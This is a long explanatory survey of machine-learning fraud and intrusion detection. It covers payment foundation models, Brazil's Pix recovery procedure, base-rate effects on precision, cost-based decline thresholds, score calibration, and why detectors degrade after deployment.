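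Decision trees suit payment records partly because each split only checks whether a value is above a cut-off, so engineers don't have to put euros, hours and counts on a common scale. Trees also find combinations by themselves, for example that a large amount is suspicious mainly when the phone is new. Training takes little enough computation to repeat often, and scoring is very fast. Ostroukhov and colleagues, who want to replace boosted trees, acknowledge that these models have historically dominated this kind of structured data. New methods are still tested against them. Han and colleagues compare their new model with XGB-Online, a boosted-tree model that Ant International refits periodically. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which tests a language-model agent on payment fraud, uses another boosted-tree model, CatBoost, as a baseline.

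The main weakness is that the trees use only the features people have built. If no feature captures a particular sequence of payments, the model cannot use that sequence, however telling it is.

Hand-written rules work alongside the score. Some enforce requirements that don't depend on probability, such as refusing any card reported stolen. Others let a bank respond quickly to new fraud. If a bank notices that thieves are buying gift cards at a particular shop, an analyst can write a rule within minutes, while a model can't learn the pattern until labelled examples are available. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* describes how merchants using Stripe Radar can also set their own conditions for blocking or challenging a payment, on top of Radar's score.

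Ant International combines the two with an "intervention budget". It acts on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores, subject to its rules, so the cut-off moves with the traffic. Other firms fix the threshold according to what each kind of error costs them. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a design for payments that AI agents make on a customer's behalf. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, and a separate decision module weighs that estimate alongside controls specific to the agent before it approves the payment, rejects it or sends it for review. This separation is sensible because a payment can look normal and still exceed what the customer allowed the agent to do.

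### Models trained on whole payment histories

Since late 2025, several large payment companies have published an alternative to hand-built features. They train one large neural network, called a foundation model, on the raw sequence of customers' payments, mostly without fraud labels, and then adapt it to particular tasks. These networks are transformers, the design behind modern chatbots, but they process payments instead of words.

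The companies train their networks on different tasks. Visa's TREASURE goes through a card's payments in order and predicts 16 attributes of the next one, including the merchant and the amount. It also predicts signals about the current payment, such as whether the bank will approve it, and its most heavily weighted target is a flag for behaviour abnormal for the cardholder. Revolut's PRAGMA hides parts of a customer's history, which includes payments, app use and messages, and reconstructs them, sometimes one value and sometimes a whole event. Engineers then adjust 2% to 4% of its weights for each task. Ant International's model learns to match the first part of a history with a statistical summary of what came next, and combines the result with conventional features and the user's connections to other users. JPMorganChase, according to PYMNTS, has built a single model for detecting fraud,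 predicting whether a payment will be authorised, and deciding on retries.

| Company | Training data | Task | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | About 6 billion transactions from 30 million cardholders | Abnormal behaviour | Visa's system in use | 111% on an undisclosed in-house measure |
| Revolut | 24 billion events from 26 million users | External fraud | A model built for the task | Precision up 16.7%, recall up 64.7% |
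| Ant International | Mainly its own payment data, size undisclosed | Card fraud in live traffic | Boosted trees, refitted periodically | Chargeback rate 28% lower while the models made decisions |
| JPMorganChase | Up to 400 billion tokens (small pieces of records) of card, bank-transfer and wire data | Card fraud | The bank's task-specific models | Up to 85.5%, measure unstated |

All of these are the companies' own measurements on private data, and most are relative changes. A 64.7% rise in recall could mean going from 10% to 16% or from 60% to 99%. Revolut's earlier model must have caught less than 61% of the fraud, because recall cannot exceed 100%. Model size also mattered, as the smallest version raised recall by 33.4% and left precision almost unchanged.

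Visa's 111% figure warrants more caution, because Yeh and colleagues tested offline on transactions from November 2022 and were still working toward full deployment. A version of the network trained only to detect abnormal behaviour was already 96% better than the system in use, so learning to predict the next purchase accounts for a small part of the 111%. Most of the gain seems to come from using a transformer on the sequence, since versions with older types of sequence network were only 40% to 44% better.

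Ant International has the strongest evidence because it ran a live experiment. From June to October 2026, it randomly assigned transactions to the new model, the boosted trees, or a neural network for tabular data already in production. For the first eight weeks, all three only scored payments. In the 0.5% of payments it scored highest, the new model caught 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 16.5% for the tabular network and 7.4% for the trees. In the second stage, each model's scores determined which payments the company acted on. The new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the trees', or 26% lower after adjusting for transaction dates. Han and colleagues also report a headline reduction of 37.88% in the overall loss rate, pooled across payment businesses, but the second-stage figure is easier to interpret.

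Two features of the experiment make even that figure less reliable. It counted only financial records received by 25 October, eleven days after the last transactions, so many late disputes are missing, though random assignment should spread them fairly evenly across the three models. The company also assigned transactions rather than customers to the models, so a thief refused by the new model could try again and be judged by the tree-based model, which would exaggerate the difference between the two.

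Han and colleagues also compared several designs on 24 million synthetic card transactions from IBM. In the top-scoring 0.5% of payments, their model caught 83% of the fraud and PRAGMA's design caught 72%. In the top 0.1%, PRAGMA's design caught slightly more, 37.7% against 36.4%. A bank whose analysts can check only one payment in a thousand might reasonably prefer PRAGMA's design.

Pre-training may help most where fraud labels are scarce. For AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business with 732 fraudulent examples to train on, the pre-trained Ant model used a tenth of the labels and caught 27.8% of fraud in the 0.5% of cases it ranked riskiest, while the same network trained from scratch on all the labels caught 10.4%. Pre-training also reduces upkeep. Mastercard, which is developing a similar model, says it currently has to build and maintain thousands of AI models for different markets, uses and customers.

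The approach is less suited to firms with little data. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CADENCE*, a forecasting model for small-business lending, note that such lenders have only tens of millions of transactions, too few for training on this scale. The approach can also fail on tasks that depend on links between accounts. Revolut's model did 47.1% worse than the existing system at detecting money laundering, because it looks at each customer's history separately while the existing system uses connections between customers. The new model was at some disadvantage, since Ostroukhov and colleagues did not fine-tune it for that task as they did for fraud, but Ant International's decision to add a network of users suggests the same weakness.

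### How much money fraud takes

Official loss figures are hard to compare with any of these results. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for using language models in card-fraud investigations, cites US Federal Trade Commission data showing that consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before. That total covers every kind of consumer fraud, including scams in which victims sent the money themselves, and leaves out unreported losses, so it gives little indication of how much card fraud the models miss.

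Companies' figures for the fraud they prevented are even harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset* reports a claim by the chipmaker Nvidia that Stripe blocked close to $112 billion of fraud in a year, about nine times the Federal Trade Commission's total. If a thief tries one stolen card ten times, such a figure may include all ten amounts, and it probably also includes some legitimate payments.

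### When nobody can take the money back

Instant transfers remove the days between approval and settlement that protect card users. Pix, the instant transfer system run by Brazil's central bank, handled 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025, worth R$2.47 trillion. A transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator of Pix for studying what banks can still do about fraud.

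After a fraudulent transfer, the victim can use a recovery procedure known by its Portuguese initials, MED. The victim's bank reports the fraud to the receiving bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account and returns it after examining the case. Usually little is left. In one case from the central bank's training material, five victims' money went to four accounts held by "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. The mules forwarded it two to four minutes after it arrived, and within five hours R$863,000 had passed through four layers of accounts.

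Central bank statistics for 2025 show that banks returned only 9% of the money in the claims they accepted. Accepted claims amounted to 0.0056% of transfers, or about one in 18,000, and averaged R$1,975. That works out to about 333,000 accepted claims and R$657 million a month, of which banks did not return roughly R$600 million. The true loss is higher, because some victims don't report the fraud.

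Under rules that changed in 2026, victims can complain directly in the bank's app, and the receiving bank must freeze the money when it is notified, not after its analysis. Since May 2026 the procedure also covers money that the first mule has forwarded to other accounts. This should help victims who notice quickly, but many do not. PixSim assumes that 35% of victims take a median of 20 minutes to report and the rest a median of 120 hours, while the first mule forwards the money after a median of three minutes.

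Most of the protection therefore has to come before settlement. Before each transfer, the paying bank can look up the receiving account's age, its recent activity and any fraud markers from other banks, which are less prominent in card fraud. It can then let the transfer through, refuse it, or hold it for an analyst for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst decides in that time, the transfer goes through.

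PixSim reproduces this process with about 1.08 million accounts and 35.7 million transfers a month. At the official rate, that means about 2,000 frauds. Each simulated transfer gets a score, and a policy decides whether to pass, hold or block it. Some of the assumptions matter a great deal:

- All banks apply the same policy.
- Scams in which the victim is tricked into paying make up 63% of fraud, a share with no public source.
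- Wrongly blocking a transfer does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount.
- Fraud consists only of cases that would lead to accepted claims.

Zeimarani and colleagues also warn that their simulated mule accounts are much easier to tell apart from honest accounts than real mule accounts are, so the absolute losses in the simulation are too low.

The clearest result is that matching analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of alerts cut the share of alerts that expired under a fixed rule from 52% to 2%, with the same total hours. When an alert expired, the transfer settled without a decision. A better model would not have helped with those alerts, because the system had already flagged the transfers.

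Team size also affected which policy worked better. A rule with fixed thresholds outperformed one that took queue length into account, but this advantage disappeared when Zeimarani and colleagues halved the team. The change was in the same direction in all twenty paired runs. An early run suggested that the queue-aware rule would perform better with two thirds of the team, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

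A model that ranked a random fraud above a random honest transfer 82% of the time reduced the money lost by about a quarter compared with no intervention. Fixed rules worked poorly with models that ranked the fraud higher less than about 90% of the time.

The simulator matches the 2025 recovery rate to within 0.6 percentage points, but that is a weak test because Zeimarani and colleagues calibrated it to 2025. It failed to reproduce February to April 2026, when banks were switching to the new procedure at different speeds. Its results for tracing money beyond the first account are projections, since the central bank had not yet published figures for that period. The finding about shifts is less sensitive to these details than the estimate of money saved, and a bank could check that finding against its own alert logs.

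## How accurate must a detector be before its alarms can be believed?

Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless cases, most of its alarms in fraud and malware detection would be false. Harmful cases are so rare that the false alarms can far outnumber them.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Failing to allow for the rarity of the disease is called the base-rate fallacy.

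### Calculating precision

Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of alarms that are right:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless and flagged. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical detectors, one for card payments and one for a gateway serving a large network.

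| | Card payments | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000,000 payments | 10,000,000 connections a day |
| Harmful cases | 1,700 (0.17%) | 100 (0.001%) |
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 1,530 | 99 |
| False alarms | 9,983 | About 10,000 |
| Precision | 13% | 1% |
| False-positive rate needed for 50% precision | 0.15% | 0.001% |

The gateway detector has better recall and a lower false-positive rate, yet its alarms are much less believable, because attacks are so much rarer there than fraud is among the payments. A second form of the rule makes this easier to see:

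true alarms / false alarms = (harmful cases / harmless cases) × (recall / false-positive rate)

There are 587 honest payments for every fraud, so for half the alarms to be right, recall must be 587 times the false-positive rate. The fraud detector's recall is only 90 times its false-positive rate. For the gateway detector the ratio is 990, but it would have to be about 100,000 for half the alarms to be right.

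Better recall does little to improve precision. Catching every fraud would raise the payment classifier's precision only from 13% to 15%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 23%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector wrongly flagged one record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct with perfect recall, and 58% with a recall of 70%. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Several detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario.

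He acknowledged that his scenario rests on guesses about how common intrusions are. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose the 10 million connections come from 20,000 devices, and the gateway judges each device once an hour instead of judging every connection. It then makes 480,000 decisions a day, and the same false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 480 false alarms instead of 10,000. A published false-positive rate means little without the unit it applies to, such as packets, connections or devices.

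The base rate in a test can be far from the rate in use. The 0.17% in the table is the fraud rate in a public set of 284,807 card payments, one of four datasets that *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses to test fraud and credit-risk models. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives a lower official figure of about one payment in 10,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, the payment classifier would catch 90 frauds in a million payments and raise 9,999 false alarms, so its precision would be 0.9%.

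Test results on IoT traffic can be even more misleading. The compressed neural network that researchers ran on a Raspberry Pi had 97% precision on test data in which about 43% of the samples were attacks. If it had the same recall and false-positive rate at the gateway above, about one in 2,200 of its alarms would be correct.

### Accuracy and the precision-recall curve

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the 10,000 payments earlier. On the million payments, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the classifier. At the gateway, it would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.9%.

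Zeng and colleagues therefore use PR-AUC as their main measure. To draw a precision-recall curve, an engineer moves the threshold from strict to loose and plots the precision reached at each level of recall. These invented settings for the million payments would give three points on such a curve:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
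| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 1,020 | 499 | 67% |
| Middle | 75% | 0.15% | 1,275 | 1,497 | 46% |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 1,530 | 9,983 | 13% |

The ROC curve, an older kind of graph, plots recall against the false-positive rate. All three settings fall within the first hundredth of its horizontal axis, and the sharp drop in precision is not visible there, though it is clear on the precision-recall curve.

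PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that scores payments at random gets a PR-AUC about equal to the base rate, so results from different datasets are not comparable. One of FraudBench's four datasets covers loans, 20% of which ended in default. A PR-AUC of 0.20 would be no better than chance on that dataset, but more than a hundred times the chance level on the card data.

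PR-AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a model with a lower PR-AUC may be better for a bank that can act on only one payment in 200.

### When should a bank decline a payment?

Precision of 13% may be good enough or far too low, depending on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C the cost of a false decline and L the loss from a missed fraud. If the bank declines the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it approves the payment, it makes a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are:

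declining: (1 − p) × C

approving: p × L

Declining is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

With C at €5 and L at €95, the cut-off is 5%. At the cut-off, the bank refuses 19 honest customers for every fraud it stops, and the 19 false declines cost as much as the fraud. Payments above the cut-off are more likely to be fraudulent, so the precision of the declines overall is higher than 5%.

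The bank can use the same costs to decide how far to loosen the threshold in the last table. Going from strict to middle catches 255 more frauds, worth €24,225, and adds 998 false declines, which cost €4,990. Going from middle to loose catches another 255 frauds but adds 8,486 false declines, which cost €42,430. The bank should therefore set the threshold somewhere between middle and loose.

L, the loss from a missed fraud, usually depends on the amount paid. The payment for the €230 headphones had a fraud score of 2.4%. If a false decline costs €5 and a missed fraud costs the full price, the cut-off is 5/235, or 2.1%, and the bank should refuse the payment, although the shopper is very probably honest. If a false decline costs €10, the cut-off rises to 4.2% and the bank should approve the payment. The decision therefore depends on C, the cost of a false decline, which is hard to estimate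 because it includes the loss of customers who quietly stop using the card.

The rule is harder to apply to a camera that may be infected, because a wrong block harms the owner while a missed infection mostly harms strangers. The internet provider must decide how much the strangers' losses should count before it can calculate a cut-off.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose a model gives a group of payments a score of 6%, but only 1% of them are fraudulent. With a 5% cut-off, the bank declines them all. For every 100 such payments, declining the 99 legitimate ones costs 99 × €5 = €495, while approving all 100 would have cost €95 for the one fraud.

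PR-AUC can't be used to find this error because it depends only on how the model ranks the payments. Squaring every score, for example, would make the probabilities wrong but leave the ranking unchanged. To check calibration, engineers group payments with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that turned out to be fraud. This is slow because fraud is rare, so a reliable comparison needs many payments. A group of 10,000 payments with a true fraud rate of 0.1% should contain about 10 frauds, but chance alone could easily produce 4 or 16.

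A common training method makes the scores badly miscalibrated. Because fraud is so rare, engineers often train on all the frauds but only a random sample of the honest payments, which speeds up training and stops the honest payments from swamping the frauds. If they keep 1,700 of the 998,300 honest payments, so that half the training data is fraud, the model learns probabilities as if half of all payments were fraudulent.

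The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let q be the model's score and β the share of honest payments that the engineers kept, here 0.0017. The corrected probability is:

p = (β × q) / (β × q + 1 − q)

After the correction, a score of 50% becomes 0.17%, the base rate, and a score of 90% becomes 1.5%. To decline only payments with more than a 5% chance of fraud, the bank must set its cut-off at a raw score of 96.9%. If it skipped the correction and declined everything above a raw score of 5%, it would refuse some payments with only about a one in 11,000 chance of being fraud.

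The formula assumes that the engineers chose the honest payments at random and that the model is calibrated on the reduced data. It doesn't work for training sets padded with invented fraud examples, because these can change more than the proportion of fraud. Engineers can instead set aside real payments in their natural proportions and fit a curve that converts each score into the observed frequency of fraud. They must also update the conversion when fraud becomes more or less common. If fraud fell from 0.17% to 0.01% of payments but otherwise looked the same, the odds of fraud for every payment would fall 17-fold.

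### Fewer false alarms, higher losses

Reducing false alarms can cost a bank money, as a study at the Spanish bank BBVA shows. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) automatically generated more than 200 features, most of them from each card's history, and trained a random forest on them. They compared it with the scores from BBVA's existing system on 1.85 million transactions, choosing thresholds to catch about 89% of the fraud.

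| Model | False alarms | Frauds missed | Value of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model | 53,592 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, scores multiplied by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The new model's precision was 41%, against 12% for the existing system. But the frauds it missed were larger, averaging €122 each instead of €26, and the total cost rose by half. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each score by the payment's amount before applying a threshold. Precision fell to about 22%, but false alarms were still 54% below the existing system's and the total cost was about €190,000 lower.

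Multiplying by the amount is close to the cost rule if every false decline costs about the same. Wedge and colleagues instead assumed that half of the refused sales would succeed on a second try and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on the rest. A false decline then costs 0.875% of the amount on average, so the cut-off is about 0.9% for payments of any size. A bank using that cut-off would refuse some payments that are 99% likely to be honest. The estimate leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customers who leave, so it understates the cost of false declines.

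The precision figures also come from a test that used only cards with fraud at some point, so about 2.3% of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the bank's full records. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same across all cards, the new model's precision would drop from 41% to about 0.4%. The false-positive rate might well differ on cards without fraud, and Wedge and colleagues had not yet tested the model on live payments.

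### What security analysts see

In 2013, thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target after staff ignored an alarm from a malware detector. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses the case to introduce a study of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed.

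The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's description of the alarms at their own centre. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command for deleting a table from a database. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

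A more accurate detector would not necessarily remove such alarms, because the missing information is about the customer's business. Analysts said they had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources of data and that they had designed themselves for the organisation. The sample was small and mostly British, and only two of the 20 survey participants used tools based on machine learning, so the complaints are mainly about hand-written signatures and rules.

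In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's tools raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine, though from 2020 software handled some of them automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% were real attacks that failed.

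Detecting a failed attack is correct, but there is usually nothing to repair, so whether it counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose. Counting alerts also exaggerates how much warning the team had. The 0.01% amounts to roughly 11,500 alerts, but only 11 attacks succeeded in the period, and network alerts could not have detected four of them. In one break-in, the attacker tried to log in to other machines from a compromised server, which produced 1,069 alerts of the same type. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

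*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether people judge alarms less well when more of them are false. The 51 participants, recruited largely through university courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and the median precision of the alarms they passed on for investigation was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they caught.

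Most of the drop in precision comes from the base rate. Someone who escalates 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones achieves 80% precision when there are 25 of each, but only 39% when there are 7 true and 43 false. The participants with more false alarms may have judged each alarm about as well as the others. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms burden people, but a session of under an hour can't show how months of such work affect an analyst.

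A second stage of detection can remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose the gateway's 10,099 daily alarms go through another detector with the same recall and false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It would pass on 98 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 91%. In practice the errors overlap, since the same unusual firmware update can trigger false alarms in both detectors. Still, Roelofs et al. (2024) report that at a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model that combined many weak alerts detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives.

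### How often honest customers are refused

Nobody has a good public count of false declines. In an October 2025 Javelin Strategy & Research survey of 5,000 consumers, described in American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*, 20% had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous 12 months. Of these, 70% thought such declines necessary. In a J.D. Power survey of 40,197 American consumers, reported by Payments Dive, a fifth said their debit card had been declined because of fraud in the past year, and 69% wanted the bank to decline suspicious purchases. Both firms are independent of the banks' fraud systems, but their counts of declined customers include those whose declines stopped actual fraud.

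Even so, the surveys put an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If a typical person makes 500 card payments a year and declines fall evenly across customers, a 20% chance of at least one decline a year implies that banks refuse about one payment in 2,200. At the 1% false-positive rate in the table, the average customer would have five honest payments refused a year. Real card systems must therefore use much stricter thresholds, though the estimate would change if a few customers had most of the declines.

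Estimates of how many customers have valid payments declined vary widely. Wedge and colleagues wrote in 2017 that about one in six had experienced this in the past year. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* puts the share affected in 2017 at one in 15.

Many of the more dramatic figures come from companies that sell payment or anti-fraud services:

- Chargebacks911, which helps shops dispute chargebacks, claims in Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025) that fraud filters can block 75 times more legitimate revenue than fraud.
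- Visa's *Fraud and risk*, a page promoting its services to merchants, reports that false positives are still rising while fraud has fallen for two years.
- The trade publication behind PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* cites an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue, and says 47% of merchants believe that up to 5% of legitimate orders are wrongly flagged. "Up to 5%" could mean almost none.

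Blocked revenue also overstates the loss, because some refused customers try again or pay with another card. A bank could better estimate its own false declines by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and counting how many the cardholders dispute. It would have to accept some extra fraud and wait weeks for the disputes to arrive.

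## Why do detectors do worse in use than in tests?

The calculations in the last section treated a detector's recall and false-positive rate as fixed, but both are usually worse in use than in tests. Sometimes the test was flawed. In other cases the data changed after the test, or the operator ran the detector on a network unlike the one that supplied its training data. Operators often can't tell how much worse the detector is doing, because they find out which decisions were wrong weeks later or never.

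### Flaws in the tests

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper.

One mistake is data snooping, in which a model learns from information it would not have in use. For instance, researchers who classify files by the strings inside them often give rare strings more weight. If they calculate how rare each string is before separating the training and test files, the weights already reflect the test files. Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates the result, because the researcher can pick the cut-off that suits those cases but cannot do the same for future traffic. Meidan and colleagues avoided this by fixing N-BaIoT's thresholds before the final test.

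Arp and colleagues also object to removing cases with uncertain labels from the test data, as Joyce and colleagues did for EMBER2024.

A fifth of the papers used data with spurious correlations, which are patterns that separate the classes in the dataset but have nothing to do with the attack. The addresses and timestamps in IoT-23 are examples.

Researchers keep using such data because little else is public. Real traffic shows what people communicate and how a provider runs its network, so companies rarely share it. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, note that public datasets are mostly synthetic, recorded in small test networks, or anonymised so heavily that they have lost much of their usefulness. Traffic is also harder to label than photographs, because it takes an expert to tell what a connection was doing. Even widely used datasets contain serious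 errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw recordings behind CICIDS2017, a standard benchmark, and had to reconstruct or relabel more than 20% of the traffic.

Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called TRUSTEE to check whether a model has learned such a shortcut. It uses the trained model and its training data to build several small decision trees that imitate the model, and scores how closely each one matches it. It then picks the tree that agrees most with the others, so that the result doesn't depend on which samples it happened to use. A network engineer can then read the tree's branches. If the tree for a botnet detector depends almost entirely on one port number, the engineer knows that the detector will fail when the botnet changes ports.

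The tree only imitates the model and may miss some of its behavior. Jacobs and colleagues make clear that finding a shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but finding none doesn't show that the model is sound.

### Change over time

Researchers call a change in the data that makes a trained classifier worse concept drift. It takes several forms:

- The inputs change. For example, a firmware update makes a camera send larger packets than any in the training data.
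- The same inputs come to mean something different. Small purchases from a familiar phone may be nearly always honest until thieves learn to take over customers' phones.
- The base rate changes, as when fraud triples during a holiday season.

K-fold cross-validation, a common way of testing classifiers, hides all of this. Researchers split the data at random into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Machine Learning (In) Security* why this suits photographs but not security data. Suppose a new botnet family appears in March and the collection runs to December. A random split puts about nine tenths of the family's samples in the training data, so the classifier easily recognises the rest. A detector in use in March would have had no examples of the family to learn from.

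Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters for Android malware in *TESSERACT*. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- Harmful and harmless apps must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can score well just by telling old apps from new ones.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

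They summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One way to summarise a detector's performance over time is to score it for each month of the test period, draw a line through the monthly scores, and divide the area under the line by the time it spans. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would give 0.7.

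Published classifiers had F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury and colleagues tested three of them on about 129,000 apps, training them on the oldest apps and testing them on apps from the following 24 months. Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 in cross-validation but averaged 0.58 over those 24 months. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions, averaged 0.32.

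Later work also found a decline, and in *AURORA* (2025) every malware classifier tested got worse over time. The size of the decline is harder to determine. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues sorted 23,190 samples from five Android malware families by date, cut each family into batches of 50, and tested how well models could tell the families apart. A neural network trained only on the first batch was right 82% of the time on average across all later batches, while one they retrained on every batch was right 97% of the time.

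That gap overstates what retraining can recover. Each retrained model learned from 30 samples of a batch and was tested on the other 20 immediately, as though labels arrived at once. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the models on the test samples, which they acknowledge makes the figures upper bounds. A model trained on only 30 examples of a family would probably do badly even if the family never changed.

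Drift also happens when nobody is trying to avoid detection. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) followed 21 types of IoT device in a laboratory for more than two years. They trained a random forest on traffic from the last three months of 2021 to recognise which type of device had produced a connection. An internet provider might use this information to warn the owners of vulnerable models. On other connections from the same three months, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.974.

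One classifier that identifies types of IoT device was left unchanged for two years. Its score began to fall in mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. It continued to recognise six of the device types, got worse at recognising eleven, and lost and then regained the ability to recognise four. In late 2022 it started to mistake a Wansview camera for an Apple HomePod speaker. A gateway that relied on the classifier to decide what each device may do would have begun to give the camera a speaker's permissions.

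### A different network or machine

A detector can also fail as soon as it is deployed, if it runs in an environment unlike the one its training data came from. Wasswa and Lynar (2025), in *Toward Real-World IoT Security*, trained a botnet detector on one public dataset, recorded in a laboratory that mimicked a smart home, and tested it on another laboratory's recordings. They then repeated the test with the two datasets swapped.

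| Trained on | Accuracy on the same network | Accuracy on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| ACI-IoT-2023 | 98.5% | 59.8% |
| IoT-NID | 97.9% | 53.1% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Wasswa and Lynar had removed addresses and timestamps from the data, so those shortcuts can't explain the drop in accuracy. They call the difference concept drift, but both networks stayed the same and only the place changed.

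One remedy keeps the classifier and trains a small extra neural network to shift the new traffic's features until their averages and spread match the old traffic's. Accuracy on the new traffic rose from 59.8% to 96.6%. This is encouraging, but both datasets contain plenty of attacks. In a home with no attacks, the extra network would match purely normal traffic to a mixture of normal and malicious traffic, and might well make some of it look malicious.

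The clearest evidence that a detector's performance depends on where it runs comes from ordinary computers. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts. Researchers usually train and test these detectors on records from sandboxes, but security products need them to work on customers' machines. Kaya and colleagues obtained records from both. Detectors that caught over 90% of malware in sandbox tests caught less than 20% on real machines. Training them on records from real machines instead raised this to just under 50%.

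Detectors do worse in use partly because some malware recognises a sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour there. The same program also does different things on different machines, depending on what else the owner has installed. In addition, many of the labels are wrong. Better training methods improved the results by 5% to 30% in relative terms, which would raise a 40% detection rate to between 42% and 52%.

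The study didn't cover IoT malware, but a cloud sandbox for router files has a similar weakness, because a bot that gets no command from its operator may do little there except scan. Even training on data from the machines where the detector is used left more than half of the malware undetected in this study, so collecting data on the devices would solve only part of the problem.

### Late and missing labels

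An operator needs to know which decisions were wrong to notice any of these failures. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period, which lasts days or weeks in card fraud. Banks must also check a new model before using it, and Solozobov estimates that six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and proof of it.

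Malware labels take time to settle too. Ceschin and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus products may not label a new threat consistently until 20 to 30 days after it appears. EMBER2024 allows for this delay with a second scan at least 30 days after the first.

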